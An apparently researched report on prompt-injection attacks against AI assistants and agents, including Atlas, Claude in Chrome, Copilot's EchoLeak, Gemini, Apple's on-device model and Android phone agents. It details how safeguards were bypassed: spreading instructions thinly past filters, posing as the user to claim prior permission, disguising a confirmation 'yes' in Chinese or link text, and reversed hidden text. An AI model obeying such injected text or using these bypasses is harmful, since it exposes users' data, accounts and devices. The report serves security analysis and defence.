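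The researchers had to get past four checks to do this. One filter looked for suspicious pages but judged only a screenful at a time, so they spread their instructions thinly over a long page. Another looked for injected commands and was much weaker in Hebrew than in English. A third stopped the agent when it navigated to WhatsApp, but not when it was already there. The fourth check was a standing instruction that Atlas ask the user before sending a message. To get round it, the researchers posed as the user and wrote that this was a test and that permission had already been given.

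Gulf News reported that the message invited each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread from one person's contacts to the next. Presumably it would spread only through recipients who passed the link to a vulnerable agent that was logged in to WhatsApp. WhatsApp's encryption stayed intact, but it could not stop an agent that was using the owner's open session.

In a second attack, which began in the same way, Atlas went to Amazon, put a tablet in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had written a limit into the browser's code that kept the agent from pressing the final purchase button. The researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this limit and failed. But the limit didn't cover orders placed through Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, so they had Atlas ask Rufus to place the order, and it did. Nobody had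 injected anything into Rufus, which received a normal request from what appeared to be the customer.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February. Zenity says there is no patch, because the product is meant to read pages and act on them, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also reported the findings as unpatched. But OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true if the updates made the attack harder without removing its cause. Whether the attacks were fixed soon mattered less for Atlas itself, because OpenAI had already decided to shut the browser down on 9 August.

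### Email, cloud files and account takeovers

Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets the company's model, Claude, operate Google's browser. One of its tools runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, on whatever page is open. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the attack begins with an email in which someone called John suggests coffee. The email also contains hidden text, fake conversation turns and an image containing instructions. The user only has to ask Claude for a summary of recent emails, without opening this one.

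Claude refused to run code that looked obviously malicious, so the researchers used the email to make a request that looked routine. It was to load a software package and generate a random identifier. They had written the package themselves and hosted it on a site with a name similar to a legitimate site's. The package returned a valid identifier but also ran their own code. That code ran as an ordinary program in the user's logged-in session, so the rest of the attack didn't depend on the model following their instructions.

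The program collected emails from the user's Gmail inbox and sent them to the researchers' server, while Claude still delivered the summary. Another version gave an outside account permission to edit every file in the user's Google Drive. Changing the password afterwards would not have removed this access, because the attacker was by then an invited collaborator. This version required the user to approve a plan of action, to which the injected text had added Google Drive.

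The researchers also took over the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude's own website. They requested a login code, login link or password reset, then read the email in the user's inbox. On Slack, they had a second copy of Claude fill in the sign-in page and got it to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by telling it the test was fake.

Zenity sent Anthropic two reports, on 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026. Anthropic closed the first as "informative" and the second as a duplicate, then told Zenity that the second was ineligible for its bug-reporting programme. Zenity wrote in August that the weaknesses remained. It published its method in enough detail for others to test these findings, but they have less outside confirmation than the attack on Comet's file access, which Perplexity reproduced.

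Other researchers reached the same kinds of data through malicious browser extensions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security built one that made Claude read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar by forging a user's click. The security company LayerX used an extension to issue commands to Claude and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The victim has to install the malicious extension first. These attacks exploited how Anthropic's extension checks who is giving commands, so they provide little evidence about whether a stranger's email can mislead the model.

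### Deleted servers and a corrupted database

Apple also claimed that hijackers can alter files permanently. The agents in the Comet and Cowork attacks copied files without changing the originals, but some of Zenity's other attacks were destructive. Zenity reports that Microsoft's agent in Edge corrupted an entire database through an administration tool running on the victim's computer, and that Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers from a user's Amazon Web Services account. In another of its attacks, Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository.

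The last two attacks planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later treated as facts about its user. Planting them took a single click by either the user or the agent, so a victim might have had to do slightly more than in the calendar attacks. The database attack required a developer tool that most people do not have. Zenity's overview describes all three in a sentence or less, so they deserve less weight than the attacks it has documented step by step.

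### EchoLeak and office data

An assistant can leak data even if it can't click on anything. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot answered employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), from researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs, describes how an outsider could extract that material with one email.

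The researchers made the email long and divided it into sections that looked like guides to subjects such as onboarding and leave. Each section repeated the same instructions, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of the email when an employee asked about any of these subjects. They worded the instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned AI, which was enough to get them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.

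The instructions directed Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had at hand into the address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying Copilot's answer would send that information out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had two further safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it missed those written in a less common notation. The Copilot page also loaded images only from approved domains, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address for them.

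SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes the data as leaving "without any user interaction". This slightly overstates it. The employee had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the attacker's email, though they did not have to click on or even open the email themselves. The attack could reach only the text Copilot was working with at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents it had just fetched. An attacker could not download the whole mailbox, and would have had to wait for an employee to ask about something worth stealing.

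Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

A similar approach later worked on Superhuman AI, an email assistant. Willison wrote that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a prompt injection in one email caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. The messages included financial, legal and medical information.

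### Photos

Photos matter in the argument over phone assistants because the new Siri uses them, along with messages and emails (Business Standard, 2026). But none of the researchers reported obtaining photos in these attacks.

Zenity lists "private photos" with tax records and personal notes among the things the Comet attack could expose, reasoning that an agent able to open one file can open another. That is sound for text, but Comet sent the stolen data out by writing it into a web address. A model can copy out a password this way, but not the millions of bytes in a photograph, which wouldn't fit in the address anyway. However, a thief might only need a description of the photo or the text in it, such as a passport number, and the model could still send those.

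Two of the attacks could take whole files. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork uploaded them, and Zenity's attack on Google Drive shared everything stored there. If the victim had kept photos in those places, the attacker would presumably have got them too, but this is an inference, and neither team attacked the photo library on a phone.

In some research, pictures are the means of attack rather than the data stolen. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but reveal hidden instructions when software shrinks them for a model. The researchers used such images to extract user data from several systems, including Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line tool.

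In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian overstated research on a hidden-audio attack presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Christian asked readers to imagine a podcast that hijacks their phone's assistant and gives criminals access to their private photos and bank accounts, then wrote that researchers had shown exactly this to be possible.

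Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied models that process sound directly instead of working from a transcript. They altered recordings so that a model would write the attacker's instruction into its response and then act on it as though the user had given it. They disguised the alterations as natural room echo so that listeners would notice nothing odd. On 13 openly available models, the attack succeeded in 79 to 96 percent of attempts on average, even with user requests the researchers had not prepared for.

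They also tried it on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. These agents made sensitive web searches, downloaded files from a source the attacker controlled and emailed out information about the user. The researchers do not list photos among the results.

The attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the method does not work directly on a model whose weights a company has not released. The commercial agents were vulnerable because their makers had released the models or closely related ones. The assistant must also be given the altered recording to process, for instance because the user wants a meeting transcribed or a song identified. Microsoft replied that the study tested direct interactions with the model and that developers can add further protections in their apps. This is a fair point about photos, since a hijacked voice model can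 send only those the app can access.

### Apple's claim, part by part

| Apple's claim | Published before 8 June 2026 | Published later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackers can steal personal data | EchoLeak, Comet, Claude Cowork | Claude in Chrome (Gmail and Drive) | Shown on several products |
| This includes passwords | Comet with 1Password | Private keys, through Antigravity | Shown, if the vault is unlocked |
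| This includes photos | No known case | No known case, though the Drive attack comes close | Plausible but not shown |
| They can permanently alter files | Little, since the agents mostly copied files | Database corrupted through Edge | Shown, but the best evidence came later |
| They can permanently alter account settings | 1Password account password | Amazon address, Drive sharing, GitHub access | Shown |

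Apple's word "permanently" fits a corrupted database with no backup better than a wrong delivery address, which a user can correct after noticing it.

Most of the attacks happened without the user's consent. The user had asked for something harmless, and the agent did something else without asking. In the attacks on Google Drive and on the private keys, the user did approve a step, but the attacker had disguised what the step would do. That is hardly consent, although the user did have a chance to refuse.

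Apple added that the risks are "quickly increasing in frequency and scope". The evidence supports the claim about scope: EchoLeak could only read and leak data, while a year later hijacked agents were changing passwords, messaging people's contacts and placing orders. There is much weaker evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, because the rise in published demonstrations may only mean that more researchers are looking for them.

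## Are the phone makers' own assistants safer?

Apple and Google's case against rival assistants is much weaker if outsiders can hijack Gemini and Siri in the same way. Researchers have hijacked Gemini on Android in two projects, the second after Google had strengthened its defences. Another team manipulated the language model built into Apple's operating systems. There is hardly any evidence about Siri AI itself because it is so new.

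### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

On 22 February 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google that a calendar invitation could take over its assistant. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), describes attacks on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and put the malicious text in the title of an invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document.

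The user still had to ask Gemini something ordinary, such as what was on their calendar that week. Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack, because people ask such questions every day. The invitation also had to appear in the calendar, and Google lets users keep out invitations from unknown senders. The researchers assume that most people keep the default setting, and they point out that a boss, spouse or former friend may count as a known sender.

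In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans each task and calls on specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and the phone's own functions. Google had tried to contain an attack on any one agent by letting only the orchestrator start other agents and by keeping each agent's working material separate. But the orchestrator read each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included event titles.

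Google's safeguards also stopped an injected instruction from setting off an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers got round this by delaying the action, a technique that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier:

1. The user asks for the week's events. The calendar agent returns the list, including the attacker's title, which begins with text imitating the end of the list.
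2. The rest of the title tells Gemini to do nothing yet, but to open the windows through Google Home when the user next says something like "thanks".
3. Gemini reads out the events, and the user thanks it.
4. The orchestrator now has a new message from the user and an instruction that ties an action to it. It calls the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

The researchers did this with real connected windows, lights and a boiler. They sorted their 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each scenario.

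| Class | How it works | Scenarios, with the researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The injected text changes what Gemini tells the user in one conversation | Abuse (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini stores a false entry and uses it in later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
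| Automatic agent invocation | Text read by one agent sets off another | Opening windows (critical), boiler (high), lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on the phone | Video stream, email theft and worm (critical), theft of meeting titles (very high), location (high), file download (medium) |

Not all 14 were new demonstrations. The disinformation case comes from Rehberger's earlier work, the phishing case extends the spam demonstration, and the worm is only a description of something an attacker could build.

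Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from a car industry standard that combines the damage an attack could do with how easily someone could carry it out. They rated 10 of the 14 scenarios high or worse, which is 71 percent, although they report 73. Their likelihood score covers factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time, but not how often an attack works, and they report no success rates.

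Some ratings also reflect more than the demonstrations achieved. Email theft is rated critical because emails can be highly sensitive, but in the test Gemini only put one email's subject line into a web address and opened it. The calendar version sent out the titles of six meetings. Neither took a whole message, a file or a photo. The video attack was a more serious breach of privacy, because when the user said thanks, the phone opened Zoom, joined the researchers' meeting and began streaming live video.

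The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android, where the operating system lets Gemini launch them.

Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. It still treated them as urgent. By 26 June it had extended confirmation prompts to more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and deployed a classifier (a separate model that screens for malicious instructions). Google said it then reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences held.

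Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good combination of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They assumed an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. But on 17 August, less than two months after Google's statement, one of the three researchers reported a way round the new defences that needed none of these. Google may not have adopted the exact combination Nassi's team had scored, but the estimate now looks optimistic.

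### How a "yes" to one question approved another

That researcher was Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by SafeBreach, describes an attack that arrives in a phone notification. On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud, so anyone who can send the user a WhatsApp message, a text or a Slack message can add text to the model's input. The victim has to ask Gemini to read their notifications and then answer it, but doesn't need to install or click on anything.

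The injected text could change what Gemini said even when Gemini used no tools. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake message from a named colleague asking the user to upload research documents to a particular Google Drive folder. The attacker did not need to know a colleague's name, because they could write the injected text so that Gemini used the first real sender in the notifications. People tend to have notifications read aloud when they cannot look at the phone, for example while driving, so they would have little chance to check.

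Yair then tried the delayed action from the first project, and Gemini refused every time. After some trial and error, Yair found that Gemini would still open the window if the user asked for this outright, or if Gemini had just asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes. Yair inferred from this behavior that Google was now comparing the user's reply with Gemini's previous message to see whether the reply made sense as permission. Google had not documented such a check.

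If Yair is right, the check was sensible, because a stray "thanks" that didn't answer a question could no longer set off an action. But it relied on the user having understood the question, or at least heard it, and Yair found two ways to prevent that.

In the first, the injected text made Gemini ask for permission in Chinese and then ask in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who speaks no Chinese would probably assume the Chinese was a glitch and say yes to the English question. Because the "yes" also answered the Chinese question, Gemini opened the window.

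The other method put the question about the window in the clickable text of a web link, which Gemini showed on the screen but didn't read aloud. Gemini then said that it had run into an error and asked whether the user was still there. A driver who answered yes without looking at the screen had unknowingly approved the action. Yair's final version combined the two methods by writing the question in Chinese and putting it in the link text.

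This is easier by voice than by text because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question and waits for a reply. An attacker can therefore make Gemini ask a question that gets the user to give the reply the attack needs.

With this method Yair regained control of the windows, lights and boiler. Restoring the Zoom attack took an extra step, because Gemini now checked web addresses against Google's list of unsafe sites and would not open ones it did not recognise. Yair noticed that an ordinary site gets a clean record after being online for a while, and that Gemini followed redirects without asking the user. A trusted address could therefore redirect the phone to a Zoom link, and in the test the phone joined the meeting and streamed video. Yair had set the phone to look for safebreach.com on a local server, so the real site never redirected anyone. A real attacker would need their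 own site with a clean record, which is not difficult to get, but Yair did not demonstrate that step.

The team also made Gemini store a memory and schedule a repeated task, which the first project had failed to do. Google seemed to apply stricter checks to these features, but the disguised "yes" satisfied them too. Gemini permanently recorded that the user's name was Danny and set up a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm.

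A wrong name is harmless, but it shows that an attacker could leave a false entry that outlasts the conversation. Because Gemini keeps its memory with the user's Google account, SafeBreach expects a false entry to affect the user's other devices. The daily task did not send the messages to anyone, but it might still help an attacker, because each reading would bring new notifications into Gemini's prompt without the user asking. SafeBreach did not report trying this.

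Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its classifier had stopped these attacks. The Hacker News reports that the change was on Google's servers, so users had no update to install, and that there is no known malicious use of the method. SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026. When Apple wrote five days later that researchers had shown how to hijack AI systems, these attacks on a phone maker's own assistant were among the newest examples.

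The Hacker News adds that Gemini cannot read notifications on the iPhone or on the web. This attack therefore could not have reached Gemini on an iPhone, where it is a rival assistant with less access to the system. Google's assistant was more exposed on Google's own phones than on Apple's because it could do more there.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple's operating systems include a small on-device language model that other companies' apps can use, for example to summarise a web page or correct the spelling in a document. Apple appears to check everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out, and blocks the request if either check finds something harmful. Researchers at RSAC, the company that runs the RSA security conference, got past both checks and explain how in *Rotten Apples*.

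The researchers first needed the model to follow their instruction instead of the app's. They used a Neural Exec, a string of characters that looks like gibberish to a person but makes a model carry out whatever instruction it surrounds. They find such a string with an optimisation procedure and can then reuse it with any instruction.

They then had to hide the harmful words from the checks, so they wrote the words backwards and put an invisible character in front of them. This character, used for languages such as Arabic, makes the text after it run from right to left. The user therefore saw the words in the normal order, while the checks received meaningless letters.

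RSAC tested this with 100 random combinations of a task an app might set, a harmful sentence and a harmless paragraph from Wikipedia. In 76 of them, the model produced the harmful sentence. One published example is an obscene insult to the user.

The same team made much larger claims in a second post. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, an attacker "might be able" to reach all of a user's fitness and health data in the SmartGym app, or the family videos they had edited in the VLLO app. The researchers did not report attacking either app. They reasoned that because both apps use Apple's model, an attacker who controls the model can reach whatever the app lets the model reach.

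This inference depends on several conditions. The attacker's text must reach the model, which happens only if an app feeds it outside material such as emails, web pages or PDFs. A mail app does this all the time, but it is less clear why a fitness app or a video editor would. The app must also have given the model access to the private data and a way to send it out or change it. If the app only displays the model's answer, an attacker can show the user a lie or a link to a fake login page, but cannot simply collect the videos. RSAC itself says the harm depends on the data and functions each developer has opened to the model.

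RSAC also estimated that 100,000 to 1 million people were using apps that exposed them to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews and assumed that 0.5 to 5 percent of customers write one. They call the estimate rough, and it includes people who used apps with Apple's model even if those apps didn't read text from strangers.

The team reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened its systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, and reviewed the technical post before it was published. RSAC had seen no sign of anyone using the attack.

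Nassi and colleagues had warned of another possible route for an attack, which they did not test. Apple's software can summarise notifications automatically when they arrive, so an attacker's message would reach a model without the user asking for anything.

### What Siri AI can read and do

RSAC attacked a model that apps use, not Siri. Siri AI, which arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026, runs on a newer generation of Apple's models, partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers.

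Siri AI can search the user's messages, emails and photos. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) gave the examples of finding a restaurant a friend recommended in a message, a confirmation number in an old hotel email and pictures from a recent trip. Siri AI can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen and look things up on the web. It can search other companies' apps too, if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's built-in search feature. This worked in a test version by July, according to *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026).

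Siri AI can write emails, edit and share a set of photos, and add a recipe to the Notes app. In the United States, its camera mode can split a bill through the payment service Apple Cash. According to *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, turning Siri AI on also merges it with Spotlight. The gesture people use to search for an app or a contact then opens Siri as well.

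No researcher is known to have stolen photos through prompt injection. Most of the hijacked browser agents had no easy way to send them, but an assistant that can find and share photos would. If someone hijacked Siri AI, it could be better suited to stealing photos than most of the products researchers have attacked so far.

In the second test version of Siri AI, Apple instructed the assistant to refuse when a user pastes in a web link and asks for a summary, according to *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* (KNTS). Siri AI could not open such links before either, and Apple did not explain the change. Text from strangers can still reach the assistant through messages, emails and answers from the web.

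Apple's own engineers consider Siri vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Secure your app*, a talk for developers at the June conference where Apple introduced Siri AI, they called prompt injection "an active research area". They warned that Siri's model chooses which of an app's actions to run, so an injection could make it misuse the app to leak or destroy data. They recommended that developers treat a user's calendar as untrusted, because anyone can send an invitation.

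The engineers also said that users are in most danger from the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Scientific American saw the same combination in the new Siri. By the standard Apple taught its developers, Siri AI belongs in the most dangerous group, along with the rival assistants that Apple wants to keep out.

The talk describes several protections and says that Apple used some of them in designing Siri AI. The most important one covers actions that apps offer to Siri. Apple's software gives each type of action a risk level, with deletion and sending data out among the riskier ones. Before running an action, the software assesses the risk from that level and what is happening on the device, and asks the user to confirm if the risk seems high.

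The engineers give a kitchen timer as an example of a doubtful case. A hijacked model could write an instruction into the label of a seemingly harmless timer, and Siri would read it the next time the user asked about their timers. Siri may therefore ask for confirmation before setting a timer in some situations but not others. Some actions also require the user to unlock the phone first, which protects against a thief more than a malicious email. Developers can add both kinds of check themselves, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an exchange on its developer forum.

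It is hard to know whether Yair's disguised question would work on Siri. With Gemini, the hijacked model wrote the question that the user answered. If Apple's operating system writes the question itself and always shows it, the model cannot translate it into Chinese or hide it in a link. The talk does not explain who writes the question or whether a spoken "yes" is enough.

### No published attack on Siri AI so far

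Nobody appears to have published a prompt injection attack on Siri AI as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that it is safe, mainly because such attacks take months to be published. The first Gemini attacks became public about six months after researchers reported them to Google. The notification attack took nine and a half months, and RSAC waited at least five. Someone who found a serious flaw in Siri AI on the day of its release and followed the same practice would probably not have published it yet.

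Researchers had some time to test Siri AI before its release, because developers got a test version in June. But Apple kept changing the software over the summer, so an attack that worked in July might not have worked in September. Siri AI's reach was also limited at first. Apple planned to release it as a beta for devices set to English, and it was not available on phones in the EU or in China.

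When Apple first announced an assistant of this kind in 2024, Willison predicted that security researchers would try to attack it as soon as they could get a test version. He imagined a text message that tricks Siri into forwarding a password reset email when the user asks for a summary of their messages. Apple then postponed the features, and no one is known to have published the result of trying this attack on the finished product. A detailed report from a competent team that had tried for months and failed would be much better evidence that the assistant is safe than the current lack of published results.

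### Can central control make up for it?

Google and Apple can reply that every assistant has flaws and that they are best placed to fix their own. They control both the assistant and the operating system, so they can fix a flaw for everyone at once without relying on another company. The dates of the published cases give some idea of how quickly they do so.

| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
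| Gemini, through invitations | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | About four months |
| Gemini, through notifications | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | 89 days |
| Apple's on-device model | 15 October 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 160 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| Perplexity's Comet (local files) | 22 October 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 112 days, including a failed first fix |

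The phone makers did not repair faults noticeably faster than the other companies. Five cases are too few for a ranking, and some faults were harder to repair than others, but Perplexity, a much smaller company with no operating system of its own, took less time than Apple. Google and Microsoft could make repairs on their own servers, as can any company whose assistant runs in the cloud. Apple's repair came in a phone software update, so people who put off installing it stayed exposed.

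Apple's control did help in another way. One update protected the users of every app that uses the on-device model, because all of those apps go through the same checks. If each developer had supplied a separate model, each would have had to find and fix the problem. But the shared checks also meant that, before the update, a single trick could get past them in all of those apps.

The phone makers can also change things that an outside company cannot, such as which apps an assistant may open and when the system requires confirmation. They cannot repair a rival's model, so if the rival decides that a reported weakness is not a fault, as Anthropic did with Zenity's first report on Claude in Chrome, the phone maker can only restrict the rival's access or wait. This is the stronger part of the platforms' argument, but it concerns what happens after someone finds a problem. These advantages do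 not make Gemini or Siri any harder to hijack in the first place, and no one has published a test that runs the same attacks against a built-in assistant and a rival on the same phone.

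## What independent agents add when they operate a phone

Gemini and Siri reach a phone's data and apps through functions that Google and Apple built for them. An independent assistant often has to use screen automation, reading the screen and simulating taps and typing. This lets it use almost any app without the developer's help, but it also creates weaknesses that a built-in assistant may not have.

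Researchers have mostly studied screen automation on Android, using open-source agents that people install and set up themselves. These agents are much less polished than an assistant a large company would release, so their failure rates are a poor guide to that assistant's. The studies are more useful for showing how attacks reach an agent.

### How an outside agent controls a phone

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked five of these agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run on a computer and control the phone over a cable or Wi-Fi through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool meant for testing apps. The user must first turn on debugging in the phone's settings. The agent then takes a screenshot, copies it to the computer and sends it to a language model that can process images. It turns the model's answer into a tap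 or typing, and repeats this until the task is done.

Other agents depend on Android's accessibility services, which are meant for screen readers and similar aids that help disabled people use apps. These services give the agent a structured list of the text and buttons on the screen, called the accessibility tree.

Neither method was meant for running an assistant. Zhang and colleagues trace several of the weaknesses they found to the lack of a dedicated interface between agents and phones, which leaves developers to rely on tools like these.

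### Attacks that start with a malicious app

All seven attacks in the July 2026 study require a malicious app on the phone, debugging switched on and an agent in the middle of a task. Most also require the app to have particular permissions. The researchers ran each attack 20 times per agent on ordinary, unmodified phones.

In one attack, an app with permission to draw over other apps covered the screen with a transparent layer containing very faint text. People generally cannot see text below about 5 percent opacity. At 2 percent, six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read it in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The same permission let the app write text in the display's rounded corners, where a screenshot includes pixels that the phone's edge hides. All five agents read that text too.

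Another attack altered the agents' screenshots. Four of the agents save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage, and the computer collects it 50 to 500 milliseconds later. An app with storage permission can change the screenshot before then, and this worked in at least 19 of 20 attempts on each of the four. It did not work on MobA, which sends the screenshot to the computer without saving a file.

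The researchers counted a test as successful if the model recognised what they had planted, which in the faint-text test was the sentence "This is a line of text". The results show that an attacker can get hidden text to the model, but they do not measure how often an agent would obey it.

In the false login screen test, a malicious app with accessibility access waited for the messaging app WeChat to open, then covered it with a copy of its login page. In every trial, all five agents tried to enter the user's credentials on the fake page. People fall for fake login pages too, but some would hesitate at an unexpected one.

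Stealing the text an agent types can be even easier. Open-AutoGLM sends all its typing as a broadcast, a message that any app on the phone can listen for. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA do this when the text contains characters such as accented letters. A malicious app with no permissions captured the text in all 20 attempts on each of these three agents. An app with accessibility access could capture typing from all five agents, but it could also record what the owner types, so the agent adds little to that danger.

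The most serious attack ran commands on the connected computer. Four of the agents insert text from the model into a command without properly checking it, so a semicolon in the text can make the computer treat the rest as a new command. The researchers opened the Windows calculator this way in all 20 attempts on each of the four. The attack failed on Open-AutoGLM because that agent passes text in a form that the computer does not interpret as a command.

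The researchers then combined several attacks against AppAgent, after a user had asked it to send a WeChat message. They used faint text to instruct the agent to wait three seconds because the network was syncing. This gave the malicious app more time to alter the next screenshot, adding an instruction to type a different message containing a hidden command. This time the model obeyed the planted text, the agent typed the message, and the computer ran the command. The combined attack needed permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage, although the study's summary suggests that an app without special permissions could do this.

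On 17 July, The Hacker News found that all five projects still contained the flawed code. The maintainers had not replied to the researchers, who knew of no malicious use.

### A tap that lands in the wrong app

Some attacks exploit the delay between an agent looking at the screen and acting, so they do not need to deceive the model about what it sees. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a malicious app, disguised as a note-taking app, that displayed a harmless button and waited for the agent to look at it. While the model was deciding what to do, the app brought a different app to the front, with another button in the same place, and the agent tapped that button instead. The agents the researchers timed took between 4 and 15 seconds to act after looking at the screen, which is more than enough time for a switch.

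The malicious app did not need permission to send texts or make purchases, because the agent did these things for it. Some of the longer attacks required the app to post notifications. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, flagged the app.

Qian's team tested six open-source agents on 15 tasks. Attacks that needed only one tap, such as sending a text message, always worked. But when a prompt asked whether to delete files, the agents accepted in only 1 of 60 attempts. The number rose to 34 of 60 when the malicious app first displayed a message about clearing a full cache.

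These tests also come closer to Apple's claim about photos than the browser attacks did, although the attack they used is not prompt injection. In one task, all six agents' taps approved a request for access to the photo album. A malicious app with this access could copy the photos without the agent's help. In another task, five of the six agents shared a photo. The researchers were testing whether agents would take these steps and did not collect anyone's photos.

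### Attacks that need only a message, a post or a web page

Sending someone a message is much easier than getting a malicious app onto their phone. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) had already warned that ordinary shopping and social apps display text from sellers, other users and advertisers, any of whom might try to mislead an agent. Zhang and colleagues suggested a variant in which the attacker hides instructions in the colours of a picture and sends it through a messaging app. They showed that models can read text hidden this way, but did not test sending the picture through an app.

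In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can only post ordinary content, such as a product review or a comment. They used an image-editing model to insert misleading text, in each app's own style, into 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, which produced 1,111 altered screenshots. They then gave five models a screenshot and a user's goal and asked for the next action. The models chose the attacker's action in 23 to 30 percent of cases.

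Success depended more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Attempts to make an agent wait, scroll or open an outside link worked most often, reaching 88 percent for one combination of model and goal. The group of goals that included riskier ones, such as getting the agent to enable a permission, had success rates of 17 to 26 percent. Attacks using Amazon screenshots were the most effective, averaging 43 percent, probably because so much of what the screenshots display comes from other users.

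This is weaker evidence than a test on a working phone. Each trial consisted of one still image and one action, so the researchers could not see whether an agent would correct itself. They also did not test the models on the unaltered screenshots, so some of the wrong actions may have been ordinary mistakes.

In *Not an A11y* (2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues ran complete tasks on real Android phones. They tested two agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. Both agents rely mainly on the accessibility tree ("A11y" is a common abbreviation for "accessibility").

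The researchers planted instructions in nine places, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries and contact notes. In eight of the nine, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the software version) and include it in the answer. They ran 420 trials, five for each combination of agent, settings, model and location.

| Agent | Success with Gemma4:31B | Success with Qwen3.6:35B |
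|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use | 75% | 15% |

The attacks through a web page and a calendar entry required no malicious app. The web page attack succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the agent and model, and the calendar attack in 0 to 70 percent. Another attack used an app that the researchers controlled, which showed the user harmless text but included an additional, invisible instruction in the accessibility tree. This attack succeeded in 40 to 95 percent of attempts. Giving MobileRun a screenshot as well as the tree reduced its overall failure rate in three of four comparisons and slightly raised it in the other.

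An attack counted as successful once a build number appeared in the agent's answer or logs, even though nothing had been sent to an attacker. A build number is also harmless, and the agents might have been more reluctant to send someone a password.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, tested attacks with more harmful goals, such as spreading a phishing link or disclosing personal information. They planted instructions in the emails, messages, posts, web pages and files that an agent would come across during 142 tasks in real Android apps. The six models carried out the attack at least partly in 40 to 67 percent of the tasks in which they reached the planted text. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 48 percent. The models completed the attack in 20 to 54 percent of all tasks, including those in which they never reached the text.

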